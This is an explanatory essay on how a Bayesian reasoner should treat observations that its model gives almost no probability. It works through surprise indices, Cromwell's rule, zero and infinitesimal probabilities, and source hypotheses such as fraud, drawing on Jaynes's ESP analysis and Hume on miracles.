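# How a Bayesian reasoner should respond to observations its model deems nearly impossible

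## What does it mean for a model to deem an observation nearly impossible?

A Bayesian reasoner assigns a probability to each hypothesis in a set of hypotheses about the world and changes those probabilities by a fixed rule after each observation. Statisticians use this method in practice, and many philosophers regard it as an account of how a rational person ought to learn.

When every hypothesis gave the observation almost no chance, the reasoner may have witnessed a fluke or may be working with the wrong hypotheses. It may also be that the event never happened, and a broken instrument or a liar is to blame. Probability theory only partly settles which of these explanations to believe.

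### Bayes' rule

The hypotheses to which a reasoner gives probability make up the *hypothesis space*. Each has a *prior*, its probability before the observation, and a *posterior*, its probability afterwards. The *likelihood* is the probability a hypothesis gave to what the reasoner then observed. Averaging the likelihoods, with the priors as weights, yields the *predictive probability*, which is the probability the whole model gave to the observation x:

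P(x) = P(x | H1) P(H1) + P(x | H2) P(H2) + …

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior of any hypothesis H:

P(H | x) = P(x | H) P(H) / P(x)

Suppose a reasoner believes a die is either fair (prior 0.9) or loaded so that it lands on five half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time (prior 0.1). The first roll is a five. That result has probability 1/6 if the die is fair and 1/2 if it is loaded, so its predictive probability is 0.9 × 1/6 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.2. The posterior probability that the die is loaded is 0.05 / 0.2, or 25 per cent.

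There is a shorter route. Mayo (2018), in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence*, points out that the posteriors of two hypotheses have the same denominator, P(x), which therefore cancels when one divides the first by the second. What remains is Bayes' rule in odds form:

P(H1 | x) / P(H2 | x) = [P(H1) / P(H2)] × [P(x | H1) / P(x | H2)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. For the die, prior odds of 1:9 times a likelihood ratio of 3 give posterior odds of 1:3, which is again a probability of 25 per cent.

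A high likelihood does not make a hypothesis probable. Mayo's example is a stock-picking newsletter whose tips are all winners. The hypothesis that its method never fails has a likelihood of 1, the highest possible, but hardly anyone would believe it, since the publisher may have listed the winners after the fact.

### Why a tiny probability is not enough

Any exact sequence of 100 flips of a fair coin has probability 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-31. Anyone who flips a coin 100 times and writes down the results therefore sees an event that improbable, nearly always without getting any evidence that the coin is unfair.

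An observation that is very improbable under a hypothesis does not necessarily make the hypothesis improbable. If a hypothesis rules out an observation and the observation occurs, the hypothesis is false, but Sober argues in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that this inference has no probabilistic counterpart. In Sober's view, a very improbable observation can only favour one hypothesis over another.

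But 100 heads in a row would alarm almost anybody, even though a fair coin is exactly as likely to produce that sequence as any particular jumbled one, so something besides improbability must explain the alarm.

The American mathematician Warren Weaver looked for it inside the model. In 1948 Weaver proposed comparing the probability of the outcome with the probability that outcomes typically have under the same model. Cook (2024), in *A surprising result about surprise index*, gives the formula:

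S(x) = (p1² + p2² + p3² + …) / p(x)

The numerator is the expected value of the outcome's probability. If there are N equally probable outcomes, the numerator and the denominator are both 1/N, so the index is 1 however large N is. Cook contrasts this with the number of legs on a person picked at random. Almost everyone has two, so the numerator is close to 1, and the index is about 1 for two legs and large for any other number.

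Weaver's own example was a bridge hand. There are more than 635 billion possible hands of thirteen cards, all equally likely, and some hand has to come up. Bunescu and Uduehi (2022), in *Distribution-Based Measures of Surprise for Creative Language*, retell the example and describe a logarithmic version of Weaver's index by the statistician I. J. Good, who took the information content of the outcome, −log p(x), and subtracted the entropy of the distribution, which is the average information content of all outcomes. For an exact sequence of 100 fair coin flips, both quantities are 100 bits, so the surprise is zero.

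It is also zero for 100 heads, which looks like a defect. The result changes if we group the sequences by their number of heads. About 10^29 sequences have exactly 50 heads, and only one has 100. With this grouping, Weaver's index is about 0.7 for 50 heads and about 7 × 10^28 for 100 heads. The index measures surprise relative to how we group the possibilities, and the formula does not specify which grouping to use.

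Smith, in *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness*, shows that ruling out improbable outcomes in advance causes trouble even when the coins are certainly fair. More than 90 per cent of the possible sequences of 100 flips contain between 42 and 58 heads, so it seems reasonable to believe beforehand that the count will fall in that range. But in a lottery where each ticket corresponds to one sequence, someone with that belief who holds a ticket with 59 heads ought to pay to exchange it for one with 58, although both tickets have exactly the same chance of winning. Smith tentatively concludes that one is not entitled to rule out any sequence in advance, including 100 heads. An earlier article, *Why Throwing 92 Heads in a Row Is Not Surprising*, reaches a similar conclusion from the opening scene of Tom Stoppard's play *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead*, in which a coin keeps landing heads.

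Smith's position is easier to accept once one notices that it assumes the coin is fair. If that assumption is beyond question, 92 heads cannot be evidence against it. But most people who see a coin land have no guarantee that it is fair. Suppose they give odds of one in a trillion that the coin has two heads. A run of 92 heads multiplies those odds by 2^92, about 5 × 10^27, which makes it nearly certain that the coin has two heads.

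### The part played by a rival hypothesis

Horwich (1982) builds an account of surprise on this observation in *Probability and Evidence*. He notes that a surprising event need not contradict anything people were actively expecting, since the explosion of the moon would surprise people who had never thought about it. But the event must cast doubt on the assumptions that made it seem improbable, because some other view of the circumstances, itself not too implausible, would have made it likely.

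Baras (2019), in *Why Do Certain States of Affairs Call Out for Explanation?*, tests the proposal on two dice that look normal. Ten rolls of one give 1642346124, and ten rolls of the other give 5555555555. If the dice are fair, each sequence has a probability of about one in 60 million. In the earlier example, the loaded die would produce ten fives about once in a thousand attempts, so the likelihood ratio in favour of loading is 3^10, or 59,049, and the reasoner's odds of loading go from 1:9 to 6,561:1. The jumbled sequence has no fives and favours the fair die by about 165 to 1.

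Even the loaded die gave ten fives a probability of only one in a thousand. Baras distinguishes two ideas that readers of Horwich have conflated: that the event undermines a background belief, and that some rival belief makes the event highly probable. A numerical example shows that the first can be true without the second. In it, a background belief starts with a probability of 0.9, and the event has a predictive probability of 0.001. The event's probability is only 0.005 if the belief is false, but that is nine times its probability if the belief is true, so observing the event lowers the belief's probability to 0.5.

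An obvious worry is that, once the result is known, anyone can propose a rival hypothesis that it had to come out that way, and this hypothesis has a likelihood of 1. The statistician Richard Royall gave an example, which Mayo examines, in which someone shuffles an ordinary-looking pack of cards and turns over the ace of diamonds. The hypothesis that all 52 cards are aces of diamonds beats the hypothesis of a normal pack by a likelihood ratio of 52. Whatever the card, some trick pack would have won by the same margin, so a rule based only on likelihoods would always favour a trick pack. Royall accepted that result as a statement about evidence and relied on prior probabilities to limit belief in the trick pack.

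Suppose the reasoner gives trick packs of this kind a total prior of 1 per cent, spread evenly over the 52 possible cards. The pack made up of aces of diamonds then has a prior of 1/5,200. Drawing the ace of diamonds multiplies that pack's odds relative to the normal pack by 52 and eliminates the other 51 trick packs, so the probability of *some* trick pack is still 1 per cent. Ten fives are different because people do load dice towards one face. The reasoner therefore has cause to give that hypothesis a larger share of the prior than the hypothesis that a magician favours the sequence 1642346124.

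Baras objects that if only rivals with a respectable prior count, Bayes' rule already explains why the reasoner comes to doubt the die, and the special notion of an event that "calls for explanation" adds nothing. This is a problem for certain arguments in metaphysics that treat the striking character of a fact as a separate reason to disbelieve that it came about by chance, but a Bayesian can accept it. Some philosophers would count any *salient* rival, however improbable, but this does worse. Baras imagines a demon who loves the sequence 613251436253 and whose existence has a prior probability of 10^-100. Twelve rolls producing exactly that sequence would raise the odds of the demon to about 2 × 10^-91, which still seems too small to matter.

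The feeling of surprise is a different matter. Harker (2012), in *A Surprise for Horwich*, argues that Horwich's definition misses important features of surprises. As Baras reports the objection, rolling ten fives with a die we had proved to be fair would still astonish us, perhaps even more. Baras replies that in that case our astonishment is no reason to think the run had a cause. Baras and Na'aman, in *What Makes Something Surprising?*, tie surprise to what matters to the person. When a couple wins a lottery at odds of 292 million to one, their friends have cause for surprise, but strangers don't. If Nostradamus had predicted the couple's names and the sum, everyone would have cause for surprise, because the win would be a reason to revise beliefs about what people can foresee. Only this last kind of surprise bears on what a Bayesian reasoner should believe.

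### Strong evidence in ordinary life

A belief can go from almost 0 to almost 1 without anyone finding it odd. In *Strong Evidence is Common*, Xu gives the example of answering "Mark Xu" when a stranger asks his name. Beforehand, the odds that a given person has that name are, generously, 1:1,000,000. Afterwards, the stranger would probably accept a bet at 20:1 that the name is on Xu's driving licence. That change requires a likelihood ratio of 20,000,000:1, or about 24 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds.

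These are rough guesses, but the ratio is so large because a person named Mark Xu will nearly always give that name, while someone with another name would have to be lying or joking and also choose this name out of millions. Xu considers a Wikipedia page that names a country's capital to be similarly strong evidence. He also suggests that working through Bayes' rule explicitly might bias people towards middling values.

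An answer to a question can be weak evidence. In *Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody of Xu's essay, someone asks the author "are you evil?" and gets the answer "no". The likelihood ratio is below 2:1 because evil people also say no.

Before Xu spoke, the predictive probability of hearing "Mark Xu" was around one in a million, so by the listener's model the answer was nearly impossible. It caused no trouble because the listener's hypothesis space contained, for every possible name, a hypothesis that predicted that name. Each had a tiny prior and a likelihood close to 1. A simple inequality, which Baras uses against some readings of Horwich, shows that the prior had to be tiny:

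P(x | H) ≤ P(x) / P(H)

If the whole model assigned an observation a probability of one in a million, a hypothesis with a prior of 1 per cent cannot have assigned it more than one in ten thousand. So when the predictive probability is very low, either some hypothesis with a very small prior predicted the observation well, as with the name, or no hypothesis did.

### When every hypothesis predicted badly

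Suppose the reasoner with the two hypotheses about the die now sees it land on six ten times in a row. The chance of this was about one in 60 million for a fair die and one in ten billion for the die loaded towards five. The likelihood ratio favours the fair die by about 165 to 1, so the probability that the die is fair rises from 90 per cent to 99.9 per cent.

The arithmetic is correct. The posterior depends only on the ratios of the likelihoods, so it would be the same if every likelihood were a million times smaller. Bayes' rule distributes belief among the hypotheses being considered, and the one that gives the observation the highest probability gains, however low that probability is. Monitoring the predictive probability would not help the reasoner either, because under these two hypotheses ten sixes are exactly as probable as the sequence 1642346124, since neither contains a five.

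The reasoner lacks the hypothesis that someone loaded the die towards six. If that hypothesis has one ten-thousandth of the fair die's prior, ten sixes make it about six times as probable as the fair die. Mayo objects more generally that likelihood ratios compare hypotheses but don't show whether any single model is adequate. Statisticians have devised tests of adequacy that need no rival hypothesis, and Howard (2009), in *Significance testing with no alternative hypothesis*, builds one on a measure closely related to Weaver's index. Others set aside some probability for a *catch-all*, the hypothesis that none of the stated hypotheses is true. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* allows that one concrete hypothesis and a catch-all are sometimes enough, but recommends having two concrete hypotheses that account for most of the evidence.

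### Four ways to respond

Someone who reads a newspaper story about a bridge player picking up all thirteen spades could attribute the hand to luck. The chance of that hand from a fair deal is 1 in 635,013,559,600. Science News' *Thirteen Spades* calculates that if each of the 10 million bridge players then in the United States had dealt 20 hands a day, they would have dealt one such hand about every eight years and eight months, on average.

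The reader could instead shift belief among existing hypotheses, such as from a fair deal to a stacked pack. Or the reader might look for a new hypothesis, some previously unconsidered way for cards to fall into suits. The remaining response is to doubt the story. A *source hypothesis* is that a report or reading resulted from error, fraud or manipulation rather than from the event it describes. Science News favours this explanation here, and suggests attributing 80 or even 90 per cent of the newspaper stories to hoaxes.

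A reader who already gave some probability to hoaxes can use Bayes' rule to compare that explanation with luck and a stacked pack, since each has a prior and a likelihood. The choice among them affects the reader's other beliefs, because a stacked pack is a reason to distrust the dealer and a hoax is a reason to distrust the newspaper. An explanation the reader hasn't thought of has no prior, so the reader must decide whether to look for one on some basis other than applying Bayes' rule to the hypotheses they already have.

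## Should anything be given probability zero?

Leaving a hypothesis out of the hypothesis space because the reasoner never thought of it has the same effect on learning as considering it and giving it a probability of zero.

### Why zero is permanent

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a hypothesis with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero whatever the likelihood. If the die loaded towards six in the earlier example had been given a prior of zero, a thousand sixes in a row would not have changed it. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* makes the same point using odds, since 0:1 multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio is still 0:1. A probability of 1 is just as permanent, because the negation of the hypothesis then has probability zero.

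This derivation assumes that P(x) is above zero. If every hypothesis with a positive prior ruled out the observation, Bayes' rule tells the reasoner to divide zero by zero. The difficulty comes from the usual formula for conditional probability:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) > 0

The philosopher Hájek, in *Staying Regular?*, illustrates the problem of conditioning on an event of probability zero with a dart thrown at random at the line from 0 to 1. The probability that it lands on exactly ½ is zero. Given that it did land on ½, the probability that it landed there is obviously 1, but the ratio formula for conditional probability gives 0/0, which is undefined.

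Conditioning on a small region and shrinking it does not reliably get round this, because the answer can depend on the shape of the region. Lindley (1980) illustrates this problem, known as Borel's paradox, in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*. A point with coordinates X and Y lands at random in a square with sides of length 1, and we want to know where it is likely to be if it lies on the diagonal X = Y. The points for which X − Y is close to 0 form a band of even width, and the chance that a point in the band has X above 1/2 approaches 1/2 as the band narrows to the diagonal. The points for which X/Y is close to 1 form a wedge that widens towards the top corner, and for the wedge the chance approaches 3/4 as it narrows to the same diagonal. Lindley concludes that the probability depends on which quantity someone measured, and that "given that the point is on the diagonal" has no meaning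 by itself.

### Cromwell's rule

The statistician Lindley proposed adding to the Bayesian axioms the requirement that "for quantities taking only a finite set of values, no probability be zero". He named it after Oliver Cromwell. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* explains that in 1650 Cromwell was camped outside Edinburgh and wanted the Church of Scotland to stop supporting the return of Charles II, so he wrote asking its members to think it possible that they were mistaken. Lindley exempts whatever logic can settle. For example, one may be certain of the millionth digit of pi after a long enough calculation.

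Lindley's main reason for avoiding probability zero is that it seems unreasonable to hold a belief that no evidence could change. He also points out that no experiment can resolve a dispute between a scientist who is certain that a hypothesis is false and one who thinks it possible. Suitable data will eventually bring them to agree if both give the hypothesis a nonzero probability.

In his best-known illustration, which Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* reproduces, Lindley advises decision-makers to "leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese". A probability of one in a million is enough. If they assigned zero, they would remain unconvinced even if an army of astronauts came home with samples of the cheese.

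Suppose someone follows the advice and gives a probability of one in a million to the moon being made of cheese, so the prior odds are 1:999,999. Suppose also that each astronaut would report cheese with probability 0.9 if the moon were made of it and 0.09 if it were not, and that the reports are independent under either hypothesis. Each report then has a likelihood ratio of 10. Five reports bring the odds to about 1:10, a sixth brings them slightly above even, and two more bring them to about 100:1 in favour of cheese.

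If each report has likelihood ratio L, a hypothesis with prior probability p reaches even odds after the smallest number n of reports for which Lⁿ is at least (1 − p)/p.

| Prior | Reports needed if L = 2 | If L = 10 | If L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 20 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 in a trillion | 40 | 12 | 6 |
| 10^-100 | 333 | 100 | 50 |

The number of independent reports required grows only with the logarithm of the improbability, so overcoming a very sceptical prior takes fewer reports than one might expect. But independence is a strong assumption, and it fails if one hoax could account for all the reports. *The Spirit of Cromwell’s Rule* likewise describes conditions that limit how far successive items of evidence should change anyone's mind, and attributes some of the unreasonable results in extreme cases to oversimplified textbook models.

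Cook borrows another example from the statistician Jim Berger. A musician correctly identifies ten extracts as Haydn or Mozart, and a drunk man correctly predicts ten coin tosses. Either record is 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely under perfect ability as under guesswork. A prior of 10 per cent for the musician's claim would rise to above 99 per cent. A prior of one in a million for the drunk's claim would rise to about one in a thousand, and another ten correct predictions would bring it to about even. A prior of zero would stay at zero. Cook describes someone who gives the drunk's claim a tiny prior as sceptical, and someone who gives it a prior of zero as closed-minded.

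### Too many possibilities

Philosophers discuss a more general principle called *regularity*, under which a rational person gives probability zero only to what they have ruled out entirely. Its plausibility depends on what counts as a possibility. Hájek notes that "Clinton is the number 17" is not a logical contradiction, though nobody needs to give it any probability. It also seems possible in some sense that no thinking thing exists, but a thinker can dismiss that. The most plausible version therefore covers only what the reasoner regards as a live possibility, and Hájek believes that even this version is false.

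Some outcomes that could happen must be given probability zero when there are too many for each to have a positive probability. At most two mutually exclusive outcomes can each have a probability of 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and so on. Going through these fractions in order would eventually list every outcome with a positive probability. But Cantor proved that no list, even an infinite one, can include all the points on a line. So if a dart is thrown at a line, every point that isn't on the list must have probability zero, even though the dart is certain to land somewhere on the line.

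*Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran, 2014) gives a more realistic case. Measurements have confined a physical constant to a narrow range, but a scientist could divide that range into n intervals that seem about equally likely. No exact value can then have a probability much greater than 1/n, and n can be as large as one likes.

Lindley had already allowed for this by asking only that the probability *density* of a continuous quantity be nowhere zero, which gives every interval a positive probability, however short. A scientist who follows that advice can get closer to the true value as measurements improve, even though each exact value has probability zero throughout. The dart is therefore a counterexample to regularity, but it does little to weaken Cromwell's rule as statisticians would apply it.

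Some philosophers still want regularity for its own sake. Brian Skyrms defended it with an argument about betting. If an event has probability zero, then giving away a bet that pays one dollar if it happens has an expected cost of zero, so the deal ought to be fair. Yet the person giving it away might lose a dollar and cannot gain anything. Easwaran replies that when two options have the same expected value, a person can still prefer the one with no risk of loss. Hájek draws a more radical lesson from a similar case, in which a person chooses between nothing and a bet that pays a million dollars if the dart lands on exactly ½. Both options have an expected value of zero, but Hájek thinks the bet is clearly better and takes this as a counterexample to expected utility theory as people usually interpret it.

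### Can infinitesimals help?

Skyrms and David Lewis suggested in 1980 that the dart's landing points could have *infinitesimal* probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. Abraham Robinson had shown in the 1960s how to construct a number system, the hyperreals, that contains such quantities.

Timothy Williamson attacked the proposal in 2007 with an argument that Easwaran restates. Suppose two fair coins are each flipped once a second forever, the first starting at second 1 and the second at second 2. Let a be the probability that the first coin always lands heads, and b the probability that the second one does. Both coins go through the same kind of sequence, so it seems that a = b. After its opening flip, the first coin is flipped at the same times as the second, so the probability that its remaining flips are all heads should also be b. But for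 the first coin always to land heads, its opening flip must be heads too, which has a probability of 1/2, so a = b/2. Zero is the only number, real or hyperreal, that satisfies both equations.

A defender of infinitesimals has to reject one of the equations. Ruth Weintraub, for example, holds that the second coin is more likely to land heads every time, since its sequence lacks a flip that the first coin's has. This view implies that the probability of an endless run of heads depends on when the run starts, even if nothing else about the coins differs. Philosophers still disagree about whether that is absurd or just an unfamiliar fact about infinity. *Infinitesimal Probabilities* (Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers, 2018) sets out a theory with infinitesimals and replies to Williamson. Howson, in *A Better Way of Framing Williamson’s Coin-Tossing Argument*, maintains that even an improved version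 of the argument fails.

Hájek's objection doesn't depend on intuitions about coins. He imagines an arms race in which defenders of regularity add infinitesimals to the available probabilities, and their opponents respond by throwing the dart at a line made of hyperreals, which again has too many points. Alexander Pruss proved that regularity fails whenever the set of possibilities is larger than the set of available probabilities. A defender could choose a new number system for each problem, but Hájek observes that this departs far from standard probability theory, which fixes the numbers first.

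Easwaran objects that hyperreals draw distinctions that correspond to nothing in a person's state of mind. He argues that no physical fact about a thinker could make one particular infinitesimal their degree of belief in an ordinary proposition. He accepts that each point where the dart could land has probability zero, and he separates these points from real impossibilities by other means, such as the set of possibilities the person has not ruled out. Hájek agrees that regularity is untenable but thinks the consequences are more serious. He proves in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* that under every assignment of probabilities, uncountably many genuine possibilities have a probability that is zero, infinitesimal, vague or undefined. He recommends abandoning the ratio formula as an account of conditional probability.

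### Conditioning on an event of probability zero

Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi each developed a theory that starts from conditional probabilities and does not define them as ratios. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, lists the main axioms. The probability of U given U is 1. Given any U, the probabilities of exclusive events add up as usual. And if V is part of X, which is part of U, then:

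P(V | U) = P(V | X) × P(X | U)

Suppose a camera shows that Hájek's dart landed on either ¼ or ½. The reasoner may have decided beforehand to give each point a probability of 1/2 in this case. The equation holds, since the unconditional probability of landing on ½ is 1/2 × 0 = 0. Giving ½ a probability of 2/3 would also satisfy the equation, and might be reasonable if the thrower aims for the middle. So the axioms allow a conditional probability where the ratio formula leaves it undefined, but the reasoner has to choose its value.

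A *lexicographic* probability system consists of several probability distributions in order of priority. When the reasoner learns that an event has occurred, it deletes every distribution that gave the event probability zero and updates the rest as usual. Halpern suggests thinking of the first distribution as the main hypothesis and the others as hypotheses in reserve.

Suppose the first distribution assigns probability 1 to a die being ordinary. The second assigns 0.8 to the die being misprinted, with a seven in place of the six, and 0.2 to it having a seven on every face. The die lands on seven. This had probability zero under the first distribution, so the reasoner discards that distribution and updates the second. The misprinted die has a weight of 0.8 × 1/6, or about 0.133, and the all-sevens die has a weight of 0.2 × 1, or 0.2. Their posterior probabilities are 40 and 60 per cent.

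With either method, a hypothesis can rise from an unconditional probability of zero, but only on evidence that also had probability zero. If the first distribution gives ten sixes a chance of one in 60 million, seeing ten sixes will not make the reasoner switch to the second distribution, even if the second includes a die loaded towards six. The astronauts' reports will not cause a switch either, because anyone who allows that astronauts sometimes lie or make mistakes gives those reports a positive probability. These theories therefore don't help with observations that are nearly impossible under a model, only with those that have probability zero.

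Philosophers have also tried to use conditional probabilities to rank events that have probability zero, so that landing on ½ comes out as more likely than a contradiction. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, gives a counterexample to the proposals of Hájek, Easwaran and Bruno de Finetti. Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, shows that four somewhat plausible claims about such rankings cannot all be true, including the claim that rational degrees of belief are real numbers. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, says that endless coin tosses and perfectly continuous spinners don't come up in scientific practice, and that for the cases that do, scientists can choose an ordinary probability measure that preserves enough regularity.

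### How small a prior can be

Easwaran points out that an infinitesimal prior stays infinitesimal after any observation whose own probability is not infinitesimal, so ordinary evidence can't make the hypothesis credible. If a reasoner gave an infinitesimal prior to the moon being made of green cheese, no finite number of astronauts returning with cheese would be enough to convince them.

A hypothesis with a positive real prior can always recover in principle, but a reasoner's evidence is limited. If all the evidence they could ever observe would favour a hypothesis by at most K to 1, a prior much below 1/K is effectively zero, at least if the aim is to reach even odds. Each roll that matches what the earlier dice-loving demon specified in advance multiplies the odds in the demon's favour by six, so with a prior of 10^-100, the demon hypothesis would need 129 such rolls to become as probable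 as chance.

Computers can round a tiny probability to zero. The standard double-precision format has no positive number smaller than about 5 × 10^-324, and the probability of a particular sequence of 1,100 coin flips is below that. Programmers usually avoid the problem by adding the logarithms of probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities.

Temporarily ignoring a hypothesis is less risky than giving it probability zero. Lindley shows that if the neglected hypotheses have a total probability of e, leaving them out changes every other probability by less than 2e. If the only neglected hypothesis is that the moon is made of green cheese, with a probability of one in a million, the change is less than two in a million. This bound no longer holds once the data favour a neglected hypothesis, and after six astronauts' reports of green cheese, that hypothesis would have a probability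 of one half. Lindley therefore recommends working with a simple model but being ready to abandon it when unexpected data arrive, which requires keeping a record of the small probabilities set aside.

### Zeros that nobody wrote down

People usually assign probability zero implicitly, through their choice of model. Lindley imagines a scientist who models a string of ones and zeros as flips of a fair coin. After 100 zeros in a row, the scientist still gives the next digit a 50 per cent chance of being a one, because the model assigns probability zero to the coin being biased.

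The obvious remedy is to treat the bias as unknown. The scientist then learns from a run of zeros, but if the digits alternate perfectly, the estimated bias settles near one half and the model again gives the next digit roughly even odds. A model in which each digit depends on the one before can learn the alternation, but it fails on 011011011…, where a one is followed equally often by a one and by a zero. A model in which each digit depends on the previous two can learn that pattern but will fail on a more complicated one. At each stage, the narrower model gave zero density to the pattern that the wider one could learn.

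The scientist cannot detect the problem by asking whether their own probabilities are trustworthy. Philip Dawid proved that every Bayesian is certain to be well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70 per cent likely will happen 70 per cent of the time in the long run. Lindley explains that this certainty is by the Bayesian's own probabilities. Someone who believes the coin is fair gives almost no chance to a long string of zeros, so they remain certain that they will be well calibrated even while the string is growing.

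Lindley says that Cromwell's rule would have avoided these difficulties. That is true for any pattern the scientist had thought of, but one can only give a positive prior to a hypothesis one has stated, or to a catch-all that stands in for the rest. A scientist could follow the rule exactly, giving every bias of the coin a generous share of probability, and still have no hypothesis in the model that predicts alternating digits.

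## When should a surprising report be put down to error or deceit?

Someone who reads about an extraordinary event has observed only the report. The relevant likelihood is therefore the probability of the report, and a report can exist even if the event never happened.

### Mrs Stewart's cards

The physicist E. T. Jaynes analyses a case of this kind in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*. In 1954 Soal and Bateman, who studied extrasensory perception (ESP), published experiments in which Gloria Stewart tried to guess cards she could not see. A guesser with no special powers should be right a fifth of the time, or about 7,420 times in 37,100 trials, with a standard deviation of 77. Soal and Bateman reported 9,410 correct guesses (25.4 per cent), 25.8 standard deviations above the expected number.

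If only chance was at work, the probability of exactly 9,410 correct guesses is about 10^-139. Since a small probability is not enough to discredit a hypothesis, Jaynes asks whether the result is just as improbable if Mrs Stewart is telepathic. The most favourable telepathy hypothesis gives her a success rate equal to the one reported, and under it the probability is about 0.005. With n trials, a reported success rate f and a chance rate p, the likelihood ratio is:

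exp( n × [ f ln(f/p) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − p)) ] )

The ratio here is about 10^136 in favour of telepathy. Jaynes warns against using the bell-curve approximation so far from the average, because it would exaggerate the ratio by a factor of more than 100 million.

Jaynes's prior odds for ESP were about one to ten billion. If chance and telepathy were the only possibilities, the posterior odds would be about 10^126 to 1 in favour of telepathy. He still didn't believe it, because the calculation leaves out other ways the figures could have arisen. The record-keepers might have made mistakes. Mrs Stewart might have been tricking the experimenters for fun, using a small mirror they hadn't noticed. The experimenters might have left out her bad days, or somebody might have invented the data. Jaynes calls all of these source hypotheses "deception", even when nobody intended to deceive.

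The table compares some of them, using made-up priors. It assumes that bad records or invented results are equally likely to produce any success rate from 20 to 30 per cent, and that a mirror is equally likely to produce any rate from 20 to 100 per cent.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, accurately reported | almost 1 | 10^-139 | about 10^-132 |
| Telepathy at the reported rate | 1 in 10 billion | 0.005 | about 1 in 700,000 |
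| Bad records | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00027 | 82% |
| A hidden mirror | 1 in 1,000 | 0.000034 | 10% |
| Invented data | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00027 | 8% |

Telepathy has the highest likelihood in the table only because its success rate was fitted to the result. Its posterior probability is still far lower than those of the source hypotheses, because their priors are so much larger.

### Why stronger results favour deception

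Jaynes makes the simpler assumption that deception could have produced the reported data about as easily as telepathy could. The two likelihoods then cancel, so the posterior odds of telepathy against deception equal the prior odds, whatever the score. A higher score lowers the probability that the result was chance and raises the probabilities of telepathy and deception, with most of the increase going to whichever had the larger prior.

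Suppose deception has a prior of one in a thousand, telepathy has one in ten billion, and either would give a success rate of 25.4 per cent. If the reported score stays at that rate as the trials accumulate, the probabilities change as follows:

| Trials | Chance | Deception | Telepathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 500 | 94% | 6% | 1 in 155 million |
| 1,000 | 17% | 83% | 1 in 12 million |
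| 2,000 | 0.004% | 99.996% | 1 in 10 million |
| 37,100 | almost 0 | almost 100% | 1 in 10 million |

Jaynes writes that sensational reports defeat their own purpose. That is a little too strong for this example, since telepathy becomes a thousand times more probable. But its probability can't rise above one in ten million, the ratio of the two priors, and the last 35,000 trials barely change it.

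For the report to make telepathy more probable than not, the following must hold, where the sum covers every source hypothesis:

P(telepathy) × P(report | telepathy) > P(chance) × P(report | chance) + Σ P(source) × P(report | source)

With so many trials, the probability of getting the result by chance is negligible. If the remaining hypotheses predict the result about equally well, telepathy is more probable than not only if its prior was higher than the combined prior of all the hypotheses of error or deceit. More trials under the same conditions therefore won't persuade sceptics. The claimant has to make deception less probable, or arrange the experiment so that deception could hardly have produced the result.

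Jaynes and G. L. Bretthorst developed a way of estimating the frequencies in a signal that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. Jaynes thinks people would have believed a claimed improvement of 50 per cent at once, but at first they found it more probable that the two were charlatans. The two won the doubters over by publishing many analyses and giving away their computer programs, so that anyone could try the method on data they chose. Jaynes also recalls that educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as folklore. They changed their minds after a fall at Laigle in 1803 left fragments for scientists to study.

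ESP researchers have found it harder to rule out deception. Mayo's blog post *Statistics and ESP research (Diaconis)* reprints part of a 1978 article by Persi Diaconis, a statistician and professional magician who had personal contact with more than a dozen paranormal experiments. Diaconis found that subjects cheated or picked up unconscious cues, and that experimenters left themselves several ways to count a result as a success. Skilled observers in the room often uncovered these problems, which are hard to spot in published records. So Diaconis recommended that magicians and psychologists regularly attend such experiments.

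Mayo doubts that giving each possible flaw a prior is a sensible way to use this knowledge. If someone claims to produce psychic photographs, it is more direct to keep them away from the film and see what happens. One commenter replies that reasoning from known flaws is a good approximation to a Bayesian calculation. Another suggests putting a prior on how far the experiment's result might differ from the true effect of ESP. Someone who has no idea how bad the experiment was will then learn almost nothing about ESP from it. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because keeping the subject away from the film is informative precisely when fraud and psychic powers predict different results. But Mayo is right that nobody could work out which check to make from a single low prior for ESP.

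### Hume's maxim

The Scottish philosopher David Hume had considered the same problem in his essay "Of Miracles", published in 1748. His maxim was that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure*, translates this into probabilities. Let M be the miracle and t the testimony that it happened. The testimony makes M more probable than not exactly when:

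P(M) × P(t | M) > P(not M) × P(t | not M)

Suppose the miracle has a prior probability of 10^-20 and the witness is an enthusiast who would certainly announce it if it happened. The report then makes the miracle more likely than not only if the probability that this witness would announce it falsely is below about 10^-20, and few enthusiasts are that reliable.

Earman accepts the inequality but considers the maxim nearly a tautology, since it requires only that the testimony be strong enough to make the miracle more probable than not. To conclude that no testimony could ever be that strong, Hume would have to give miracles a prior of zero, with the consequences that Cromwell's rule is meant to avoid, or rely on facts about the witnesses. Early editions of the essay said that testimony for a miracle could never amount even to a probability, but in 1768 Hume changed this to say that it never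 had.

Hume would accept that the whole earth had been dark for eight days if the testimony was extensive and uniform enough. But if historians agreed that Queen Elizabeth had died, been buried for a month and then returned to rule for three years, he would conclude that her death had been faked. He was stricter still about miracles offered in support of a new religion. He thought sensible people could reject these without further examination, because such stories had fooled people so often.

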